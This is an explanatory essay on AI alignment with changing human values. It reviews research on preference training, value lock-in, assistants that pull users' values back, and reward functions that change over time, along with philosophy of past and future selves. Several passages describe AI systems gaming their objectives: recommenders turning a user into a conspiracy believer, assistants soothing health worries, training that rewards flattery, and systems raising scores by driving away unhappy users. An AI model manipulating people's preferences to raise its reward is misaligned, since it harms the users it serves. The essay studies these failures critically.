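This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same position and differ in style, such as length or tone. To test this, the researchers had a language model generate 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct Preference Optimization raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the labels favoured support, but moved it only partway towards opposition when the labels favoured opposition. A reinforcement learning method that penalises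 departures from the earlier model had almost no effect in either direction.

A developer could add a year of new ratings and improve the chatbot's tone without changing its values. If public opinion on an issue has shifted, the comparisons need to include answers that differ on that issue, and the training method has to allow the model's position to change. Measuring the model's positions before and after the update would show whether it worked. Changing the example answers is more direct than adding ratings, but it can also shift values nobody meant to change.

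New training data can reintroduce an older model's values. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models trained on WildChat became more neutral because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Their results may not hold for much larger commercial models, though they cite a 2026 report of a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### How an assistant can hold its user back

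The DeepMind paper models what happens when an assistant learns a user's values and influences them at the same time. It tracks three quantities: the user's values V, the assistant's estimate of them M, and her surroundings E, which stand for the values that work best in current social conditions. Without social influence and random exploration, the changes at each step are

change in M = L · (V − M)

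change in V = A · (M − V) + W · (E − V)

The assistant's estimate follows the user at rate L. The assistant pulls her back towards that estimate with strength A, and she learns from her surroundings at rate W. (The paper calls A "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures influence, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the term is unusual.)

Suppose the surroundings move at a constant speed v. After a while, all three quantities move at that speed and the gaps between them stay the same. For the estimate to move at speed v, L · (V − M) must equal v, so the estimate trails the user by v/L. The user has to move at speed v as well. Her surroundings pull her forward by W times her lag, while the assistant pulls her back by A · v/L:

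W · lag − A · v/L = v

lag = v · (1 + A/L) / W

This agrees with the paper's derivation, which writes the same result as v(A + L)/(LW). For v = 0.01 and W = 0.1, it gives these distances:

| Assistant | User behind surroundings | Estimate behind user |
|---|---|---|
| No pull (A = 0, L = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pull, slow learning (A = 0.2, L = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pull, fast learning (A = 0.2, L = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.02 |

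The assistant's pull triples the user's lag. If the assistant learns faster, most of the added lag disappears, because it is then pulling her towards more recent preferences.

Fast learning has no downside in this model because the assistant observes her values exactly. With real feedback, L works like exponential discounting with a factor of 1 − L. If the assistant receives one noisy answer per step, raising L from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the effective sample from 19 answers to three. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustment may make the system oscillate.

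The lag grows if the user learns about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model, some of what she takes to be her surroundings is really the assistant's estimate of her values. If half of it is, her lag in the table's second row rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

Another extension comes closer to a shared model. It adds a fixed document of principles, C, which pulls every assistant's estimate towards itself with strength c:

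change in M = L · (V − M) + c · (C − M)

Suppose two groups have best values of +1 and −1, and a document is at 0. With c = L = W = 0.1 and A = 0.2, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The document draws them together even if they never meet.

The paper concludes that such a document would pull users off target without slowing their adaptation, but its analysis assumes that the surroundings stand still. If the surroundings keep moving, the same equations imply that users eventually move at only half their speed. The gap then grows without limit until someone revises the document. In this model, the error caused by an assistant that learns slowly does have a limit.

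### Trust traps and slow recovery

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants with 60 dimensions of values, usually for 10,000 steps. Users did worse as the assistants' pull grew stronger. They also took longer to recover after a sudden change in their surroundings, especially when A was above 0.25 and L below 0.1.

The simulations include what the paper calls trust traps. A user relies on her assistant more when its estimate is close to her own values:

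chance of using the assistant = e^(−5 · gap²)

The gap is the distance between the user and the estimate, and the formula doesn't include her surroundings. The gap is 0.1 in the first two rows of the table, so she uses the assistant 95% of the time in both, although she is three times as far behind in the second. The assistant also acts on its outdated estimate when she delegates tasks to it. Her result falls from 0.93 to 0.73 on the paper's measure of success, which has a maximum of 1, but she sees no sign of this in her relationship with the assistant. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it also hides the gap, which she could otherwise have noticed.

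The paper's appendix proves that the effect of a shock always dies out eventually if all the rates are positive, so the word "trap" can suggest more permanence than the equations support. In one run, an extreme shock came at step 30 of 150. Users with weak assistants (A = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strong ones (A = 0.5) remained far from their surroundings. With the default values of L and W, about 37% of the initial distance should remain at the end of the run under strong assistants, and 6% under weak ones. In a longer run, the users with strong assistants would have recovered too.

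The lag also depends on how the surroundings move. The paper treats the lag under constant movement as a lower bound for a changing environment, but its simulations mostly use random steps with no overall direction. A user stays closer to surroundings that keep doubling back. With the default settings and no social influence, she trails steady movement by a distance of 40 steps, but random movement by only about four. The lag formula therefore fits sustained trends better than fluctuating norms.

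A sustained trend can itself slow down if institutions respond to public opinion. Suppose the surroundings move towards users' average values at rate k, in addition to an outside push of speed v. Their actual speed is then

v / (1 + (k/W) · (1 + A/L))

With k = 0.05 and the other values unchanged, they move at 67% of the outside speed without the assistants' pull and 40% with it. The paper calls this "double stagnation", meaning that assistants slow their users, who in turn slow the institutions that would otherwise have pulled them forward.

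### Are the surroundings always right?

In all these results, distance from the surroundings counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues describe this measure as a proxy for happiness or successful coordination, not as an ethical standard. They accept that resisting a social process can be morally necessary, and they list as a limitation that the model cannot separate adaptive from harmful change.

The paper proves that under constant drift, any increase in the assistant's pull makes the outcome worse. This result depends on the assumption that the user's surroundings are always where she ought to be. Without that assumption, the equations still predict how far people move, but not whether they are better off.

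Suppose instead that a hate campaign shifts the surroundings by one unit for 20 steps and then ends. With W = L = 0.1, a user whose assistant exerts no pull moves 86% of the way towards the campaign's values. With a pull of A = 0.2, she moves 54% of the way. The pull that delayed good change also limits this harmful change, but it slows her return. Twenty steps after the campaign ends, she is still 19% of the way towards the campaign's values, compared with 12% without the pull.

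The paper's proposed remedy has the same weakness. It reduces A when a user's values are far from those her surroundings favour, and raises L so that the estimate catches up. (If only A were reduced, the estimate would stay at her old values and pull her back once A recovered.) The system would have to know which values her surroundings favour, and it would weaken the pull towards her old values as readily during a hate campaign as during a moral advance.

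### When a model's influence returns as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a different mechanism, in which people and a shared model each update on their own beliefs, repeated back by the other, as if they were new information. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which is a stronger condition than the slow recovery in the DeepMind model.

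In their mathematical model, n people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with some error. Each person reports a belief to the language model, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. People treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports. Let a be the weight the model gives each person's report and b the weight each person gives the model's answer, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. On each round trip, the weight of the old evidence is multiplied by

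n · a · b

When the product is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. When it is above 1, errors in the earliest measurements grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false value. In numerical tests with 15 runs at each setting, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

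With 100 people, a and b need only exceed 0.1 each. The condition is much harder to meet if the model averages its users' evidence instead of adding it up. Each person's weight is then 1/n, and lock-in requires b to exceed 1, so people would have to trust the model more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. Personalisation replaces one large loop with many small ones, each with a single user and the condition a · b > 1.

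This can be consistent with the DeepMind result that assistants should learn from users faster, because the two models vary different things. L sets how quickly new data replace old data, while a sets how much independent evidence the system assumes it has received. A developer could update a model often and still give less weight to feedback that the model's own answers had influenced.

The mathematics also assumes that there is a true answer, but many questions of preference have none. Qiu and colleagues studied opinions by simulating 100 people who consulted an authority about four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The authority summarised the group's own views and presented them back to the group as expertise. Over many rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, and the result held in eight runs. But one small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the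 authority and all 100 people, and nobody received new evidence.

The researchers then looked for the loop in WildChat, using about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, this variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from influenced users.

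A change in the mix of users could explain a shift in the whole dataset, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't yet know why variety fell. A new version might suit a narrower range of tasks. People can also raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot without coming to agree about them.

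### Distorted from the start

Simulated opinions can converge for a reason unrelated to feedback. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave 1,238 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey. The values covered two scales, from traditional to secular and from a focus on survival to one on self-expression. The simulated people averaged about six conversations each, on topics such as retirement age and AI in recruitment. Three language models each simulated the whole society separately, and another model judged which values each person expressed.

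By the stricter of two standards, only 1.9% to 6.4% of individuals drifted, depending on the model, but the society as a whole no longer resembled the survey.

| Model playing the society | Expressed assigned values at first | Drifted later | Traditional and survival-focused at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% |

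Only 10.3% had been assigned the combination in the last column. The share with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%.

Most of this distortion can't be drift, because more than half of the simulated people did not express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. Atif and colleagues used those two conversations as the baseline for measuring drift, so their drift rate excludes the initial mismatch. It may also understate later change, because they compared the baseline with each person's whole history, which includes the first two conversations. But even a drift rate several times higher would not account for the overall shift.

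A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would conclude that conversation had made the society more focused on survival. The same problem could affect simulations of lock-in, including the Reddit one. If a language model already leans towards certain views, the people it simulates may converge on them with or without an authority. A comparison group whose members never consult the authority would help separate the authority's influence from the model's existing leanings.

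Simulated users are therefore also a poor substitute for repeated surveys. Removing age, religion and other background details from the descriptions helped, and GPT-4o then expressed the assigned values 71% of the time in a smaller test with 82 people. It still failed to express them more than a quarter of the time, an error that would exist even if nobody's values had changed.

### Following, predicting or holding steady

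Even a perfect survey would measure only what people value now. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that a system that merely follows public values tends to reinforce the status quo, including moral errors the public has yet to recognise. They therefore built tests of whether an AI system can follow values as they change, predict future changes, and avoid holding back change when its answers influence people. They trained language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to represent the people of each century.

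One group of methods retrained the AI system on the preferences of the latest century, and another extended the trend in preferences into the future. With Direct Preference Optimization, retraining did slightly better at following (7.03 against 6.95) and predicting (31.7 against 31.3), while extending the trend did better when the system influenced people (39.0 against 36.7). With reinforcement learning, extending the trend was clearly better at following and predicting, but broke the model when the system influenced people. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and say that the texts lack cultural diversity and that their simulated people reflect historical values only to a limited degree.

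*ProgressGym* scores a system by how close it comes to the values of later centuries, so it shares the DeepMind model's difficulty. Its creators chose not to assume that moral progress takes any particular direction. But later values are not always better, and a system that extended the trend while tolerance was declining would adopt intolerant values before society did.

The opposite worry is that a system which follows every shift would be unstable. It would pass on a moral panic as readily as a considered change of mind, and an organised group of raters could change it for everyone at once. It would also follow noise. Suppose support for some behaviour rises by one percentage point a month, and a developer surveys 1,000 new people each time. Chance alone typically makes two such surveys differ by about 2.2 points, so monthly revisions would mostly track sampling error. After a year, support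 would have risen by 12 points, which is hard to mistake for chance.

Waiting a year leaves the model 12 points out of date just before each revision. That may be acceptable for a contested moral question but needlessly slow for the length of answers, where users notice a mistake quickly and the developer can easily reverse it. A developer could revise style often, but change the treatment of abortion or immigration only after several surveys show the same shift and people have had time to debate the reasons. This delay would hold back both harmful and beneficial changes, and the developer can't tell from the surveys which kind is under way.

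## Whether to serve earlier, current or later preferences

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which wishes an assistant should follow when a person's wishes change. Better detection of drift wouldn't answer this, because an assistant that knew exactly what Alice wanted then and what she wants now would still have to decide whether to order the food.

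The case is harder if the assistant has influenced Alice's preferences. Suppose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health did this better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. She now approves of how the assistant treated her, though she would have been horrified at the start.

### A decision process in which preferences change

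Developers who use reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function that scores each step. They try to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person has a state of mind θ, and each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the situation s and the state of mind together:

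T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = chance of moving to s′ and θ′ after action a

Every reward function can score every step, including steps at which the person has a different state of mind. This matters because people have views about how others should treat them if they change. The state of mind, θ, includes beliefs, emotions and hunger as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from human feedback pick these up too. Alice's craving on one evening can therefore count as a change in θ without being preference drift.

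A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to choose which reward function to use to evaluate each step, and that choice doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### A recommender and a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. He scores each step as follows.

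| Bob's state of mind | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

No policy is best for Bob both in his original state and as a believer. He originally wants the recommender never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, but once he believes, he wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops believing.

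One natural idea is to score each step by what Bob thinks at that step. He starts in his original state, so the first conspiracy video scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Over H steps, the totals are

always show conspiracies: −100 + 100 · (H − 1)

always do nothing: 10 · H

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 points and showing conspiracies scores 0. Over three, showing conspiracies leads by 100 to 30, and its lead grows with every further step. Compared with doing nothing, it scores 110 points less at the first step and 90 more at each later one, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss.

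If Bob's original self is allowed to score becoming a believer below −100 so that his objection outweighs all the later steps, his believing self can score his enthusiasm higher in response, and neither has a reason to stop. This is a problem for the reply that Bob should have given a lower score if becoming a believer is really so bad for him.

A second story is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones. No formula that uses only the scores can give both answers, because the scores are the same in both stories.

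### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts. The table uses Bob's case and two others. In one, an assistant can push a man called Derek to become a poet, and in the other, a website can show its users clickbait.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Makes Bob a believer if it counts three steps or more |
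| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Makes Bob a believer even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how her state of mind develops | Permits only inaction in most of the examples |
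| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that someone has picked as the right one | Pushes Derek into poetry if the designer picks his ambitious state |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, each with a veto | Permits only inaction for Bob |

Some existing methods resemble these objectives under simplifying assumptions. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on human comparisons resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. This training also rewards flattery or a hidden flaw if it makes annotators like the answer more.

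A system that maximises initial reward can still change a person's preferences as a side effect of satisfying the original ones, even though it ignores later preferences and so seems to gain nothing by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score it −10 at every step. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it still scores every step by his original ambition. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since he would have kept that ambition without the assistant.

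Initial preferences can also be a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Updating the reward model regularly may not help. If developers first consult Bob when he is a believer, the recommender keeps him one and he asks for more of the same at the next update, which is value lock-in for a single person.

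### Why a different time horizon doesn't remove the problem

Bob's recommender misbehaves only when its horizon (the number of steps it counts) is three or more, so shortening the horizon looks like a solution. A shorter horizon does rule out slow forms of influence, because a system can't discover them in training if they take longer than the horizon. It also leaves less time for later gains from influence to make up for the initial losses.

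A theorem in the paper makes the second point general. It covers problems with two states of mind, no randomness and a change that the person can't reverse. If some policy gives a higher average real-time score per step after the change than any policy gives without it, then a long enough horizon makes it optimal to cause the change. The cost of getting there is paid once, while the gain recurs at every step. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when the recommender stops, but the same reasoning applies.)

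However, some influence raises scores immediately. Clickbait raises a user's score at the first step but leaves her disillusioned, so her later scores fall. A system that optimises only the next score will show clickbait every time. Optimising over more steps lets it take the later losses into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also reward the system for building an addictive habit in the user, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to discover.

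In some cases, influencing preferences is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing scores 1 at every step, while influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then one less at each later step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead through step 15. At 16 steps, inaction leads again, by 16 to 15. A developer who tested only horizons of five and 20 steps would find no incentive for the system to influence anyone, and could then release it with a horizon of ten, at which influence is optimal.

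### A veto for every possible preference

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, does allow influence, but only if every state of mind the person could reach considers the policy at least as good as inaction:

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another.

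Showing Bob even one conspiracy video fails the test, because his original self scores that step −100 instead of +10. Only inaction passes, although as a believer he would score inaction −100 too. The more states of mind a person could reach, the less the rule permits, because each one adds a possible veto. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

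The rule's result also depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means that Alice's assistant ignores her request and no food arrives, ordering the food fails the test because it makes her earlier self worse off. If it means that the assistant doesn't exist and she orders the food herself, ordering passes, and blocking her order fails because it makes her present self worse off. The paper's stated aim is to compare outcomes with those in a world without the system, which favours ordering, but a developer could reasonably program either version.

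A policy can pass the test and still leave the person discontented. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is somewhat implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system frightens him about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. The policy passes because he would prefer drinking two units to one in every possible state of mind. But his own score at each step falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries and still misses his target.

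### Past desires and a weighted sum of selves

The poetry example comes from a puzzle Parfit published in 1984. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

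Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, disagrees with Brandt. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, whose values she has to combine when she makes a decision:

value of an option = Σ P(outcome) · Σ (weight of a self · that self's utility for the outcome)

The first sum runs over outcomes and the second over selves. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probabilities come from the present self alone, because her current beliefs should already take account of what she learned earlier. Her current values don't take account of her earlier values in the same way, so the rule has to include the earlier values separately.

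Suppose that refusing Alice's order is worth +10 to her earlier self and −6 to her present self, with ordering at 0 for both. If w is the weight of the earlier self, refusal wins when

10w − 6(1 − w) > 0, or w > 6/16 = 0.375

With equal weights, refusal is worth +2. If the earlier self has a weight of 0.25, refusal is worth −2, so the assistant should place the order.

Adding a future self brings back the problem of influence. Let the weights be 0.2 for earlier Alice, 0.5 for present Alice and 0.3 for Alice next month. If she will then value the refusal at +4, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.2 = +0.2, which narrowly favours refusal. If the assistant can soothe her worries so that next month she would value the refusal at −4, the total is −2.2. An assistant that applies the formula could therefore change the result by changing her preferences. Bob's case has the same weakness, since equal weights for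 his selves at the three steps favour conspiracies by 100 to 30, exactly as real-time reward does.

### Objections to the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, beliefs or values. He also argues that rationality doesn't require equal weights, since these could alienate a person from her own decisions. This freedom may be welcome to someone reflecting on her own life, but an assistant's developer has to choose a specific number, and in Alice's case the choice between 0.3 and 0.4 determines whether she gets her meal.

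The threshold is also valid only if both selves measure value on the same scale. If earlier Alice's +10 should be +20, the required weight falls from 0.375 to about 0.23. Choices show how strongly a person prefers one option to others at the time, but not how a unit of value in spring compares with one in autumn. Carroll and colleagues' real-time totals also require a common scale, because they add the scores of Bob's different selves.

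Another worry is that the verdict may depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He and all his future selves value adopting her at 2 and not adopting her at 1. He then divides the outcome of adopting her according to whether Sophie is introverted or extroverted, and supposes that his liking for each temperament will change as he learns about her. In the 2018 manuscript, this lowers the value of adopting to 0, so the verdict changes to not adopting.

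That calculation gives the two temperaments equal chances at the end of every path, which conflicts with the beliefs he has assigned to his future selves. With probabilities that match those beliefs, adopting is worth 2 under both descriptions. The verdict can still shift in other cases, such as when a later self's tastes correlate with facts she doesn't know. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or future self would care about anything further. An assistant could hardly do this for Alice, since it would have to foresee everything she might come to care about.

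The most basic disagreement is whether past selves deserve any weight. Pettigrew compares them with other people who have made sacrifices for us. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and Roshni may reasonably consider her late grandmother's hopes when deciding whether to go to university. In another, Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. She now wants to be a physicist, and her place at university depends partly on that earlier work. Pettigrew argues that a person who has justly benefited from such sacrifices may, and sometimes must, give her past selves some weight.

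By this reasoning, Alice's earlier self has a stronger claim if months of dull dinners have improved her health. But Pettigrew doesn't count a hardship as a sacrifice if the person accepted it to get something in return. If earlier Alice ate those dinners to put her later self under an obligation, they create no such obligation.

### Binding commitments and the right to revoke them

In spring, Alice stated a preference about food and told the assistant how to treat her if she later asked for something else. A request for short answers normally overrides an earlier preference for long ones, but an instruction to refuse future requests would be pointless if every future request cancelled it.

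People make such commitments for different reasons. Alice may have expected to be tempted while her values stayed the same, in which case her commitment would help her follow values she still has. Fernando, in one of Pettigrew's examples, expects his values to change. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision once he opts in. He likes the idea now but knows that after retiring he will prefer to leave the money to his children, so opting in would hold him to values he has given up.

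The same request can come from a change in values or from an emotion that interferes with choice. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with his choice, so Bill shouldn't call the priest. Economists, by contrast, often model temptation as a brief switch in preferences. Brenda, also an atheist, converts when she sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her new values. Alice's request could be like Bill's or like Brenda's.

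Pettigrew's account concerns what a person should choose for herself, so it doesn't imply that a nurse should keep the priest away from Bill. An assistant that overrules a person needs further justification, because it might mistake a real conversion for panic and she may have a right to make her own mistakes. Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences imply for autonomy. Alice's earlier consent provides some justification, which Bill's nurse would lack, but only for what Alice agreed to at the time.

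On Parfit's view of promises, as Pettigrew reports it, a person can release someone from a promise only if she is strongly connected psychologically to the self who received it. Being the same person isn't enough. If the assistant's commitment to Alice were such a promise, she could cancel it during a craving a week later, when she had hardly changed, but perhaps not 20 years later, with an entirely different outlook. This seems the wrong way round for a personal assistant, because Alice could cancel the commitment when she was tempted, which is when she wanted protection, but might be unable to after a considered change of values. It is more sensible to treat the instruction as a setting that belongs to the user, with a procedure for changing it that she chose in advance.

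That procedure could specify the rule's purpose, what it covers, when it ends and how she can revoke it. For example, Alice might ask the assistant to refuse fast food until her blood test in June, unless she cancels the rule with a day's notice. The notice period stops her from dropping the rule during a craving, but she can still end it if her preferences change. Developers should also allow exceptions for emergencies and for situations she didn't anticipate when she set the rule. If the only open restaurant on a long journey sells burgers, for instance, refusing to order wouldn't serve the rule's purpose.

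### When to follow, ask or wait

Waiting gives the assistant evidence about whether a change will last. Suppose Alice's request has a 20% chance of reflecting a lasting change and an 80% chance of being a craving. The chance that she repeats it the next day is 90% if she has changed and 10% if it was a craving. A repeated request multiplies the odds of a lasting change by nine, which raises the probability of one from 20% to 69%. If she doesn't repeat the request, the probability falls to about 3%.

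Whether 69% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose now that the assistant should follow a lasting change and resist a craving, so the only uncertainty is which one it faces. Let F be the harm of following a request that it should have resisted, and R the harm of refusing one that it should have followed. Following is better when

probability of a lasting change > F / (F + R)

With a harm of 10 for wrongly following her request and 6 for wrongly refusing it, the threshold is 62.5%, so the assistant should refuse tonight and order tomorrow if she asks again. The next table varies the first harm and keeps the second at 6.

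| Request that conflicts with an earlier instruction | Harm of wrongly following | Follow above |
|---|---|---|
| Give a long answer after "always keep it short" | 1 | 14% |
| Order fast food after a ban | 10 | 63% |
| Spend savings that the user had locked away for a house | 100 | 94% |

These invented numbers illustrate how much more evidence the assistant needs when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Delay can also do harm, sometimes more than a mistake would. If a user asks to cancel a contract an hour before it renews and the assistant waits a day, the contract will renew despite her request.

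Asking Alice is useful only if the question can distinguish temptation from a change of mind. She will say yes to "Do you really want this?" in either case. "Is this an exception, or do you want to end the rule?" is more informative, and so is a question at a quieter time, such as the morning after. However, the assistant cannot learn from her answer how much weight her earlier self deserves. If she says that she still wants to eat healthily in general but wants a burger tonight, the facts are clear but the two wishes still conflict. The procedure she agreed to in spring is then a better basis for the assistant's decision than weights chosen by a developer.

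The assistant should also consider where the new preference came from. If it has spent a month reassuring Alice about fast food, it has partly induced her request and has less reason to drop the rule. A company that earns a commission on each delivery would profit from treating every craving as a change of mind. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' interests, and that even developers who cared only about those interests would have no clear solution.

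### When the earlier and later groups are different people

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend to a society if each reward function represented a group's combined preferences at a given time. The formulas would stay the same, but the "earlier self" would include people who have since left the group, and the "later self" people who previously had no say.

Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users want it to refuse to write crash diets. Two years later, 50 of the original 100 have left, 50 new users have joined, and only 40 of the current 100 want the refusal. Perhaps 30 of the 50 continuing users wanted it at first, and the same 30 want it now, along with ten of the newcomers. Then nobody who stayed has changed their mind, and the developer faces an ordinary disagreement between people. If support among the continuing users has instead fallen from 30 to 20, at least ten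 of them have changed their minds, and the questions about Alice apply to them.

The weighted sum is harder to defend for a population than for one person. If refusing Alice is worth +10 to one of her selves and −6 to another, she may lose now but benefit later. In a population, the +10 and the −6 can go to different people, and those who lose may never be compensated. Some of the +10 may even belong to former users, whom the chatbot's answers no longer affect.

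Commitments also have much less authority over newcomers, who never agreed to the rule an earlier majority made, than over Alice, who agreed to her own. The developer may still have good reasons to keep the rule, such as protecting people who are vulnerable to eating disorders, but it can't rely on the newcomers' consent to justify it. Where a choice affects only the user, such as the length of answers, giving each user a separate setting avoids the conflict.

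Pettigrew also applies his principle about sacrifices to groups and generations, so people who benefit from what others gave up may be obliged to give some weight to those others' wishes. This could be a reason to give some weight to the preferences of early users who volunteered many hours to improve a shared system. It would not cover paid annotators or people who left ratings to get better answers for themselves, because they expected something in return.

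Turnover gives a system another way to raise its score. Suppose 60 users score a chatbot +1 and 40 score it −1, for an average of 0.2. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 0.5, although the chatbot hasn't improved for anyone. A developer who maximises the average satisfaction of current users may therefore reward a system for driving away the people it serves badly. To prevent this, the developer can keep counting users who leave, at least until finding out why they left.

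## What makes a changing preference informed

An informed preference is the one a person would have with relevant information and adequate reflection. If one of Alice's two wishes about food were better informed than the other, her assistant could follow that one, with less need to weigh her earlier self against her present one. Suppose she asks for fast food because she has read, wrongly, that her condition always clears up by itself. The assistant can correct the mistake, and what she wants afterwards is a better guide than her original request. Philosophers disagree about how much information an informed preference requires, and about whether someone with all that information would still speak for the original person.

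### Preferences with full information

The economist Harsanyi gave a clear version of the idea in the essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He starts from "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. But people also want things that turn out badly for them, so he distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

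Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which wouldn't work against it. Medicine A would, so his informed preference is for A, although he has never expressed it. Nobody can observe such preferences directly, because they describe what a person would want in conditions that may never occur. The paper also tests the theory on drug addiction. If an addict concludes after careful thought that he should stop, and seeks treatment, his informed preference is to stop, even if he gives in to the next craving. But it is to continue if he decides, after equally careful thought, that he is better off that way. By this test, Alice's instruction in spring would take priority over an evening's craving, but not over a considered decision to eat what she likes.

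When Harsanyi adds up preferences across a society, he leaves out sadistic, envious and malicious ones, even those people would keep if they knew all the facts. So a preference can be informed without giving anyone else a reason to satisfy it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with relevant information at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it survives. Brandt required only the information available in the person's day, whereas Peter Railton's 1986 account requires full information and treats the informed self as an adviser. As Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, on Railton's account something is good for a person if a fully rational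 and informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. Treating the informed self as an adviser allows for the two selves' different needs. For example, someone who knows every street doesn't need a map, but she would want her less informed self to carry one.

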